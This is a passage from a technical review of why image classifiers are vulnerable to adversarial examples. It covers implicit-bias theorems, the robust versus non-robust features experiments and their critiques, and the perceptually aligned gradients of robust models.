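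Their own theorem is about networks trained on $m$ points on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, with two labels and every pair of points close to perpendicular. A robust two-layer ReLU network for these points is easy to write down. It has a separate unit for each example that responds to no other example, so an attacker has to move a point by a distance of order $\sqrt{d}$ to change its label. No network could be more robust than this by more than a constant factor, because the points themselves are only that far apart.

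Gradient descent with very small steps ends up somewhere else. Earlier work had shown that once such a network classifies all its training examples correctly, continued training drives it towards a solution of

$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i N_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

or at least towards a point that meets the usual first-order conditions for one. Here $N_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output on example $i$, and $y_i$ is that example's label. In words, training looks for small weights that still classify every example with a fixed margin. Vardi and colleagues proved that every network satisfying those conditions is fragile when the two classes are reasonably balanced. A single change, of length about $\sqrt{d/m}$, reverses the label of every training example if one adds it to one class and subtracts it from the other.

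The reason is that each unit's weights become a sum of training examples with signs set by their labels. A change to the input built from the signed sum of all the examples therefore pushes every unit in the wrong direction at once. This change depends only on the training data, so it works on every two-layer network that gradient descent could reach, whatever its width. This would explain why attacks transfer between networks, this time with the learner at fault.

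The case against the paradigm needs a theorem like this one, in which a robust solution exists but the optimiser reaches a non-robust one instead. But the robust network is little more than a lookup table for the training points, and the theorem doesn't compare the two networks on new inputs. The theorem also holds only when the number of examples is at most about a third of the number of dimensions. For handwritten digits with 784 pixels, that means at most 261 images, whereas the actual training set has 60,000. Vardi and colleagues relaxed this limit for larger datasets in which only a few examples lie exactly at the margin. In experiments, the same change to the inputs also flipped almost all the predicted labels in datasets much larger than the number of dimensions.

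Spencer Frei and colleagues answered the lookup-table objection in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023). They proved that when the data form well-separated clusters, gradient descent finds two-layer ReLU networks that classify new points accurately. Those networks are vulnerable to small changes in the input, although much more robust networks of the same type exist.

A modest change to the architecture reverses this result. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), Hancheng Min and René Vidal kept the clustered data and the standard objective but raised the output of each ReLU to a power. Each unit then learns a single cluster, whereas a plain ReLU unit tends to learn a blend of all the clusters in its class. With this change, gradient descent produces a robust network without any adversarial examples in the training data. A 2025 follow-up proved that when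 the cluster centres are perpendicular, the resulting network is as robust as any classifier can be. These proofs, too, cover only two-layer networks on very neatly clustered data.

Changing the objective can have a similar effect. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses gradient descent on a linear classifier trained against an $L_\infty$ attacker. The weights move towards the robust maximum-margin direction, which leaves the most room between the classes after the strongest allowed attack. An earlier proof of this required steps that shrink exponentially with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, making them too small to be practical in high dimensions. The preference for large margins that produced fragile networks in Vardi and colleagues' setting produces a robust classifier here, because training measures the margin under attack. It is therefore hard to read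 the inductive-bias theorems as showing that gradient descent is fundamentally wrong, since in the cases mathematicians can solve, replacing the activation function or the objective was enough for robustness without changing the optimiser.

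## Experiments that separate robust from non-robust features

Theorems about idealised data don't establish which patterns a network learns from photographs. Ilyas and colleagues studied this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by editing the training data. They built some training sets in which only non-robust features predict the label, and others from which they tried to remove those features. They then trained new networks on each set in the standard way and tested them on ordinary photographs. In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper and the team's replies.

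### Defining a robust feature

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for a problem with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. How furry an animal looks could be a feature, and so could a faint texture that has no name. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

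$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho$$

This means that $f$ tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if this still holds after the worst permitted change to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes within the perturbation budget. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. One example is the average of the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' toy model. Standard training rewards only the first condition, so it does not penalize a network for using non-robust features.

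The definition has loopholes. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked at linear features, which are weighted sums of the input values. For a linear feature with weights $a$, the left-hand side of the second condition becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

where $\|a\|_*$ is how far an attacker can move the weighted sum per unit of budget, and $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is how much that sum varies across real pictures. Goh computed both terms for the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs, and no single direction stood out as both useful and fragile. But it was possible to construct such features. One way is to add up many fragile features that are each nearly useless. Another is to mix a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one, and this mixture meets the definition even though everything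 predictive in it is robust.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, the original team (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepted that the definition allows such mixtures but argued that the experiments rule them out. If the features were such mixtures, an attack would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the attacked pictures would learn nothing that helps with real photographs. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) called the definition vacuous because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features in this sense, and the case for them rests on the experiments more than on the definition.

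### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

The main experiment tests whether adversarial changes carry information about real photographs. For CIFAR-10 it has these steps:

1. Train a network on the original pictures in the standard way.
2. Choose a target class $t$ for each training picture.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD towards $t$, with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5.
4. Store the altered picture with $t$ as its label.
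5. Train a new network from scratch on the stored pictures, and test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, this budget is equivalent to moving every value by about 2 on the 0–255 scale. To a person, the stored pictures look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. If the attack exploited only quirks of the original network, the new network would learn those quirks and score around 10% on ordinary pictures, which is chance for ten classes. It did much better:

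| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into nine broad animal classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. The result also held on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where the networks trained on random targets scored 55% and those trained on fixed targets scored 44%.

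With random targets, a picture's visible content initially has no connection with its new label, but the attack can create a weak one. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can shift by 0.1. After the labels are randomized, the attack raises this feature slightly in every picture labelled "cat" and lowers it slightly in every picture labelled "dog", and a new network could learn from the difference.

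Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated how much this matters. Using only ten provably robust features, Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-target pictures, and it classified 23.5% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. This is a lower bound, since a more complex classifier might extract more. So a sizeable part of the 63.3% may come from robust features. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but that is the figure for Restricted ImageNet.)

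Fixed targets are a harder test because they make robust features misleading. Each class takes the label of the next class in the list, so every dog is labeled "frog". A network that relied on visible content would learn to call dogs frogs and would misclassify nearly every ordinary picture. Leakage doesn't help, because a small change to the picture can't reverse a robust feature. Goh's ten robust features scored 6.8% on this version, which is below chance. The network that scored 43.7% must therefore have learned mostly from non-robust features, and those features must also be present in unaltered photographs.

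As a control, Ilyas and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained network, whose answers mostly stay the same when pictures are altered within the budget. A new network trained on the fixed-target pictures from this attack gave the correct label to only 5.8% of ordinary test pictures. It gave the shifted label, such as "frog" for a dog, to 65.5% of them.

The fixed-target set also tests inductive bias fairly directly. In the training pictures, the visible object and the adversarial change both predict the label, so a network can fit the data using either. When the attack came from a standard network, the new network gave the correct label to 43.7% of ordinary test pictures and the shifted label to 16.2%, so it relied more on the adversarial change. But this result depends on the details of the experiment. When Nakkiran repeated it with a smaller network and $L_\infty$ attacks, the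 new network gave the correct label 23.7% of the time and the shifted one 40.4%, so it relied more on the visible object. The test also favours non-robust features, because PGD strengthens them until the original network is confident in the target class. It therefore doesn't show which features a network would rely on more at their natural strength.

Eric Wallace, another commenter, suggested that the altered pictures might just pass on what the original network had learned, as when one network trains on another's answers. He showed that networks can also learn from other kinds of wrong labels, for example learning to recognise digits from pictures of clothing. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis, because copying the original network's features helps on real photographs only if those features are predictive in them.

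They had also found that networks of other designs could learn from the fixed-target pictures. The designs that learned most from them were the most vulnerable to attacks transferred from the original network. One would expect this if attacks transfer because networks share non-robust features.

The main result has held up in recent work. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reached 62.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target experiment on five sets of medical images. Their networks scored 59.2% on a set of tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on a pneumonia test, where guessing gives 50%. Because they chose the targets at random, some of this accuracy may also come from leakage.

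### Removing the fragile features

In the opposite experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to delete non-robust features from the training pictures. They used an adversarially trained network, assuming that it relies mainly on robust features. For each training picture $x$, they picked another training picture at random and adjusted its colour values by gradient descent to solve

$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

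where $g$ gives the values in the network's last layer before its output. The finished picture $x_r$ gets the label of $x$. It should contain whatever the robust network uses to recognise $x$, while its other patterns come from the random starting picture and have no connection with the label. As a control, the team made a second set in the same way using a standard network. On CIFAR-10, with budgets measured in $L_2$, the results were:

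| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | Robust accuracy, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, "robustified" pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, control pictures | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training can therefore produce some robustness on suitable data. Engstrom and colleagues call the robustified dataset a counterexample to any claim that a component of standard training, such as gradient descent, leads to vulnerability on every dataset.

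This only partly rules out the optimiser as a cause of the vulnerability. The team made the pictures using a robust network, which they got by adversarial training. A person still had to supply information about which changes leave the label alone by choosing a perturbation budget, and that information reached the new network through the data instead of the objective. The experiment shows that gradient descent can use this information, but not that it would find robust features in unmodified photographs.

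Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, tried to make robust training data without using a robust network. They used a form of kernel regression that describes infinitely wide neural networks. Its predictions have an explicit formula in terms of the training data, so they could compute how to change each training picture to reduce the loss under attack. A classifier trained on 5,000 optimised pictures of handwritten digits had 96.3% ordinary accuracy and 76.6% accuracy under PGD attack.

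However, classifiers trained on such pictures did badly against attacks that don't rely on gradients. Their gradients with respect to the input had almost vanished, so PGD couldn't find the adversarial examples that still existed nearby. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same problem in networks trained on Ilyas and colleagues' robustified pictures once the budget was large enough.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that Tsilivis and colleagues left out the usual random flips and crops of the training pictures. Li's team used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 to test networks trained on robustified pictures. Robust accuracy was 8.2% without flips and crops in training and 19.5% with them, close to the original 21.9%. Some of the robustness therefore seems to be real, but it is much less than adversarial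 training provides.

The gap is even wider in $L_\infty$. Crawford and colleagues found that standard training on robustified pictures gave 42.2% robust accuracy at a budget of 3/255 and just 2.0% at 8/255, while adversarial training gave 83.2% and 61.6%. To find out why, they used the network trained on robustified pictures to build another set by the same method. The new pictures looked much more like those made with a standard network than like those made with a robust one. Non-robust features had come back, although the training pictures were supposed to lack them.

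Crawford and colleagues explain this by suggesting that robust features are partly built out of non-robust ones. If so, the features a network uses depend on how it processes pictures as well as on the dataset. This is evidence that inductive bias plays a role. The data explanation predicts that standard training will produce a robust network once the non-robust features are gone, and at 8/255 it did not. But the procedure may have left some non-robust features in the pictures, because Ilyas and colleagues had no access to the features that the robust network ignores and could only approximate their goal.

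### A mismatch between two distances

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple problem that shows how a feature can be both predictive and fragile. The two classes are drawn from normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. A learner that estimates these quantities by maximum likelihood classifies a point $x$ by the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$.

Suppose each point has two coordinates. The first has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second has a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Each mean is two standard deviations from zero, so the coordinates are equally useful. The learner weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 4 and 40, and classifies 99.8% of ordinary points correctly.

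An attacker who can move points by 0.2 in $L_2$ will move them almost entirely along the second coordinate, where the two class means are also 0.2 apart, and accuracy falls to about 49%. A classifier that used only the first coordinate would correctly classify 97.7% of ordinary points and 94.5% of attacked ones.

The learner in effect measures distance in standard deviations, while the attacker's budget is an ordinary straight-line distance. A non-robust feature is a direction in which a short step by the attacker's measure is a long one by the learner's. Ilyas and colleagues proved, for a slightly simplified attacker, that the extra loss from an attack is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions, so that the two measures agree. (This compares datasets with the same total variance.)

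In this model, adversarial training still learns the true means, but for small budgets it replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for equal variance in all directions, and $\lambda$ gets smaller as the budget grows. The learner then uses a blend of its own distance and the attacker's. In the example, setting $1/\lambda$ to 0.01 changes the weights from 4 and 40 to about 3.7 and 6.1.

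Judged by the data alone, the second coordinate is as legitimate as the first. It is a problem only because people want the classifier to ignore changes they consider small. Ilyas and colleagues therefore regard adversarial examples as a "fundamentally human" phenomenon, and adversarial training as a way to impose a human preference on the features a network learns.

The preference need not reduce accuracy. The paper also describes a two-dimensional dataset on which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, yet training with any standard loss produces a different one that is accurate but fragile. Adversarial training finds the robust classifier, so in this case the standard objective causes the fragility.

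Results of this kind may not carry over to photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a classifier for two normally distributed classes can reach perfect ordinary accuracy even after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker, whose changes leave almost all the training points mislabelled. This doesn't happen on CIFAR-10. The Gaussian model is best taken as an illustration of what a non-robust feature could be, while the evidence that photographs contain such features comes from the mislabelled pictures.

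### Adversarial examples that are just bugs

Nakkiran showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using features of the data. His attack on a network $f$ looks for a small change to a picture $x$ that minimises

$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the target class $t$. The second keeps ten other networks $f_i$ predicting the correct label $y$. These networks have the same architecture but different random starting weights. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the attack fooled $f$ on 98.6% of images, but it transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

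New networks trained on the altered pictures also learned nothing useful about real photographs. In the fixed-target experiment, one such network classified 2.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly and gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time, so it had learned from the visible content. With PGD, the network classified 23.7% correctly. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and got accuracies of 7.8% with fixed targets and 11.3% with random ones, which is about chance.

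Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. In their view, fixing a network's bugs would still leave it open to attacks on features. They also saw the result as support for their account of transfer, because the examples that didn't transfer were the ones a network could learn nothing from.

Nakkiran had to add a term to the attack to make it avoid features, and he notes that standard PGD finds them. Crawford and colleagues measured how often successful attacks find bugs instead. They counted an attack on one network as a bug if it hardly changed the answers of four others trained from different starting weights. By their loosest threshold, about 40% of successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network were bugs at a budget of 3/255, but only 0.2% were at 8/255.

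They then trained the network with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly. This cut the share of bugs at 3/255 to about 16% but did not make the features more robust. The average change needed to manipulate shared features stayed at about 3/255, while adversarial training raised it to about 13/255.

This measure would count a flaw as a feature if networks with the same design shared it. One of Davis's readers raised the same objection about programmers who write the same bug. The fixed-target experiment partly addresses this objection, since a shared flaw unrelated to real photographs would not help a new network classify them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial vulnerability to interference between features inside the network.

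Nakkiran also constructed a dataset that, he argues, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each picture is all black or all white, apart from a little random noise in each pixel, and 10% have the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 then flipped its prediction on almost every test picture.

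The cause is overfitting to wrong labels. To fit a black picture labelled "white" among many black pictures labelled "black", the network's output has to change sharply over short distances, which makes it fragile. The network was still robust after a single pass through the training data, and Engstrom and colleagues note that standard networks don't become vulnerable on this dataset without label noise or overfitting. Here the vulnerability is a patchable defect, since cleaner labels or earlier stopping would prevent it.

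### Beyond small changes

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued in their comment that the paper had found a special case of a known problem. Researchers who study distribution shift, where test data differ from training data, had long known that networks rely on superficial patterns that stop working when conditions change. For example, networks had reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet pictures filtered to leave only fine detail, which look plain grey to people. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues had likewise argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that errors under attack and errors under random noise are two forms of the same phenomenon.

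On this view, research on small adversarial changes is too narrow and may do harm. Gilmer and Hendrycks cited a result in which adversarial training reduced accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. The training had made the network less sensitive to fine patterns but more sensitive to broad ones such as fog.

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that researchers should study a much wider set of changes. But they said that most people had regarded sensitivity to noise as a flaw that better models would lose, not as a sign that the models were using predictive features. They had also argued in their original paper that linking adversarial examples to errors on noisy inputs does not explain why networks are sensitive to noise.

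In tests by Mouton and colleagues, adversarial training improved average accuracy under corruptions such as blur, noise and contrast changes on four of five medical image datasets. On the tissue images, average accuracy under corruption rose from 24.9% to 45.8%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. The benefit of giving up non-robust features under a shift therefore seems to depend on which patterns the shift disturbs.

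Non-robust features can also cause errors on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' mistakes to non-robust features. These features are useful on average, which is all the standard objective requires, but not on every image.

### Features tied to one training objective

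All of these experiments used networks trained to predict labels. Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are still useful under other objectives, and compared four of them:

- Supervised learning predicts each picture's label.
- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for differently altered copies of the same picture.
- Masked image modelling fills in hidden patches of a picture.
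- Diffusion models learn to remove noise that the trainer has added.

They followed Ilyas and colleagues' method, using a robust supervised network to build a robust set of pictures and a standard one to build a non-robust set. They trained networks on both sets with each objective, then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal representation. They divided each classifier's test accuracy by the accuracy reached when training on the original pictures, and took the lowest of the four ratios as the overall score.

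On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust ones 0.307. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they scored 0.672 and 0.134. Yet in Ilyas and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, which used labels only, the two kinds of feature had looked about equally useful. Li and colleagues also found that attacks transferred well between different network designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained with different objectives, even with the same design. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training and don't capture what the pictures show.

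The comparison puts non-robust features at a disadvantage, though. In the non-robust set, the visible content comes from a random starting picture, and only a faint pattern matches the label. Three of the four objectives use no labels, so they do not specifically train a network to represent that pattern rather than the visible content. A low score is therefore unsurprising, even if the pattern is a real regularity in photographs. The result does show that much of the value of non-robust features depends on the objective of predicting labels.

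Other objectives have non-robust features of their own. When Li and colleagues extracted features from a contrastive network, these gave 60.0% accuracy under contrastive learning but only 18.7% under supervised learning. Changing the objective also did little for robustness. Even on the robust dataset, networks trained by contrastive learning kept only 0.2% accuracy under attack at 4/255, and those trained by masked image modelling kept 2.7%. None of the four objectives includes an attacker, and each leads networks to its own non-robust features, which suggests that predicting labels is not the whole problem.

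### Consequences for the case against the paradigm

Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial vulnerability as "a fundamental consequence of the dominant supervised learning paradigm". They mean that standard training rewards accuracy alone, so a network will use any pattern that improves accuracy, whether or not people can see it. If this is right, making networks better at the standard task won't remove adversarial examples. The same is true in Tsipras and colleagues' toy model.

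This counts against the idea that adversarial examples are an ordinary defect that someone will eventually patch, and it fits the definition of misspecification. But the misspecified part is the objective, combined with data in which fragile patterns actually predict the label.

The role of inductive bias is less clear. Engstrom and colleagues allow that perhaps only certain architectures can learn the features that cause adversarial examples. Non-robust features return after training on robustified pictures, which suggests that the learner matters as well as the data. But showing that inductive bias is the main cause would require a comparison with a different kind of learner, trained on the same photographs with the same objective.

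## Why the gradients of robust models look meaningful to people

In the dataset experiments, researchers infer from a network's accuracy which features it uses. They can see this more directly in the input gradient that attackers use, which is computed for the loss or for the score of a chosen class. The gradient has one number for each colour value, so they can display it as a picture.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the toy model of one strong and many weak features, compared such gradient pictures for different networks. For standard networks the pictures looked like random speckle, while for adversarially trained ones they followed edges and other parts of the image that matter to people. The researchers had done nothing to the values except clip and rescale them for display.

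Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD with much larger perturbations than those used in training. Against a standard network, the attack produced a noisy version of the original picture, but against a robust network, the result often looked like a member of another class. Researchers say a network has perceptually aligned gradients when the input changes that most raise a class score look to people like features of that class. Tsipras and colleagues described their experiments as only exploratory.

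Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, later measured the difference. They correlated gradient strength with edge strength at each pixel across 10,000 ImageNet images. The correlation was −0.45 for a standard network and +0.56 for an adversarially trained one, so the standard network was more sensitive in flat regions than at edges. The robust network's gradient was also about a hundred times smaller, measured by the sum of its absolute values.

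We would expect robust models to have smaller input gradients, because a one-step $L_\infty$ attack raises the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. But this doesn't explain why the remaining gradient looks like part of an object.

### Making pictures with a classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the property to generate images. They fitted a normal distribution to the training pictures of a class, drew a blurry starting image $x_0$ from it, and ran PGD to find

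$$x = \underset{\|x'-x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L(x', y)$$

where $y$ is the class they wanted. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a common design, with default settings apart from the adversarial training. Using the same kind of optimisation, they also filled in missing parts of photographs, sharpened low-resolution ones, and turned sketches into realistic-looking animals.

On ImageNet, the robust classifier's pictures had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. The score is high when a separate classifier recognises the pictures confidently. But the robust classifier did worse on a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, scoring 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer to other classifiers and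 so inflate the Inception Score. The classifier could generate recognisable features of a thousand classes even though it labelled only 45% of real photographs correctly.

These results left open whether the effect came from robustness in general or from adversarial training in particular. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its scores over many noisy copies of the input:

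$$\hat f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+u)\big]$$

For their main experiments, they trained the underlying ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with random noise added, without adversarial examples. They then ran PGD on the smoothed classifier, estimating each gradient from 20 noisy copies. The $L_2$ budget was 40, equivalent to changing every colour value by about a tenth of its range.

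The altered pictures again looked like the target class, so adversarial training isn't necessary for the effect. With a large noise level $\sigma$, PGD tended to produce a single instance of the target, while with a small one it scattered features around the picture. Even the better images often lacked coherence. One picture of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes.

*Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) reports the effect beyond classifiers, in networks that label every pixel of a picture. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), gradients from a robust classifier steered an image generator towards better pictures than a standard classifier's gradients did.

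### Robustness off the data manifold

Most possible arrangements of colour values look like static. Researchers commonly assume that photographs lie close to a curved surface, called the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than a picture has colour values. Some small changes to a picture, such as a slight turn of an animal's head, move it along this surface, while others, such as added speckle, move it off.

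Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, use this picture to explain the effect. They call a model off-manifold robust if random changes that leave the surface affect its output much less than random changes in general. They prove that, for very small noise, off-manifold robustness is the same as having gradients that lie along the surface.

The proof is short. Let $f$ be the score of one class, and split its gradient into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. A small change $u$ alters the score by about $u \cdot \nabla f$. If $u$ is normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the average squared change is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. If the noise is confined to directions that leave the surface, the average is $\sigma^2\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f\|^2$. The ratio of the two is

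$$\frac{\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

which is also the share of the squared gradient that points off the surface. When it is small, following the gradient changes a picture in ways that photographs actually vary, and the result looks meaningful.

Srinivas and colleagues explain why a good classifier should be off-manifold robust by considering the Bayes-optimal classifier, an ideal model that gives the true probability of every class for every picture. Suppose a dataset shows cats and dogs against backgrounds unrelated to the animal. Changing the background doesn't change the true probability of "cat", so the ideal classifier's gradient is zero there and highlights only the animal. They call the informative part of the picture the signal and the rest the distractor. They prove that the ideal classifier's gradients follow only the variation of the signal, and hypothesise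 that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they do this.

However, true probabilities are undefined for images that never occur, which are the images that matter for off-manifold robustness. Srinivas and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the ideal classifier on a noisy version of the data. They acknowledge that the data could be extended in other ways. So how the ideal classifier should behave off the manifold depends on the choice of noise as well as on the photographs.

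Their explanation for real networks relies on a trade-off in training. Consider an objective that penalises the size of the gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L + \lambda\|\nabla^{\text{on}} f\|^2 + \lambda\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f\|^2\big]$$

The penalty, with strength $\lambda$, treats all directions alike. But a network must respond to changes along the manifold to tell classes apart, so shrinking that part of the gradient raises the loss $L$. Shrinking the off-manifold part doesn't, so training should reduce it first. In the two-Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, robust training also turns the gradient towards the line joining the class means.

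Srinivas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by training ResNet-18 networks with three robustness methods, each at many strengths. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them. To avoid judging alignment by eye, they compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, which point towards more probable pictures. They scored the match with a measure of visual similarity that is itself based on a neural network.

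All three methods showed the same pattern:

- With weak robustness, the networks were accurate but more sensitive to changes off the manifold than along it, and their gradients looked noisy.
- At intermediate strengths, which the paper calls Bayes-aligned, off-manifold sensitivity had fallen while sensitivity along the manifold had hardly changed. The networks were still accurate, and their gradients were the most similar to the diffusion model's.
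- With excessive robustness, the networks stopped responding to changes along the manifold as well. Accuracy dropped steeply and the gradients became less aligned.

The fall in alignment at high strengths is good evidence for the account, because we would not expect it if more robustness simply gave more meaningful gradients. The evidence for the distinction between signal and distractor is more limited, and comes mainly from handwritten digits with an added letter "A" unrelated to the label. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

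Srinivas and colleagues say that they have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness. They also say that the diffusion model is only a stand-in for the ideal classifier. This stand-in is imperfect because its gradients also include changes that would make a picture more typical regardless of its class. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model* (2022) offers a different probabilistic explanation of why adversarially trained classifiers can generate images.

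### Training for aligned gradients instead of robustness

If robustness produces aligned gradients, aligned gradients might also produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training networks on unaltered pictures only, with the loss

$$L(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{C} \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f(x)_t,\; g(x,t)\big)\Big)$$

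The first term is the ordinary loss. The second compares the direction of the network's gradient for each of the $C$ classes with a target direction $g(x,t)$. It ignores the gradient's length, so it doesn't directly reward small gradients.

The difficulty is to find target directions without using a robust network, which would make the test circular. Ganz and colleagues tried four sources. Three of them point from the current picture towards a representative of class $t$, which is either one arbitrary training picture, the average of all the training pictures in the class, or the class member nearest to the current picture. The fourth uses a diffusion model trained on the same dataset. By Bayes' rule,

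$$\nabla \log p(t \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid t) - \nabla \log p(x)$$

so subtracting the model's general direction from its direction for class $t$ leaves the change that makes class $t$ more probable.

A toy problem illustrates the method, using points on a straight line in a plane, with the two classes in alternating clusters. Standard training classified every test point correctly but placed the boundary so close to the line that moving a point slightly off the line fooled the network every time. The ordinary loss does not favour a more distant boundary over this one. Networks trained towards the nearest member of the other class placed the boundary further away and kept 75.5% accuracy under the same attack.

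On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 gave these results under AutoAttack:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, $L_2$ budget 0.5 | Robust accuracy, $L_\infty$ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aligned to one picture per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned to class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Aligned to nearest class member | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
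| Aligned to diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, $L_\infty$ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
| Adversarial, $L_2$ | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |

The aligned networks are much more robust than the standard one, though adversarially trained networks are more robust still when the attack matches the one used in training. Alignment did better on STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training pictures, where adversarial training struggles. Aligning a network to a diffusion model gave 43.5% robust accuracy at 4/255, against 28.3% for $L_\infty$ adversarial training. On the harder Tiny ImageNet, the best aligned network reached only 5.5% robust accuracy under $L_\infty$ attack.

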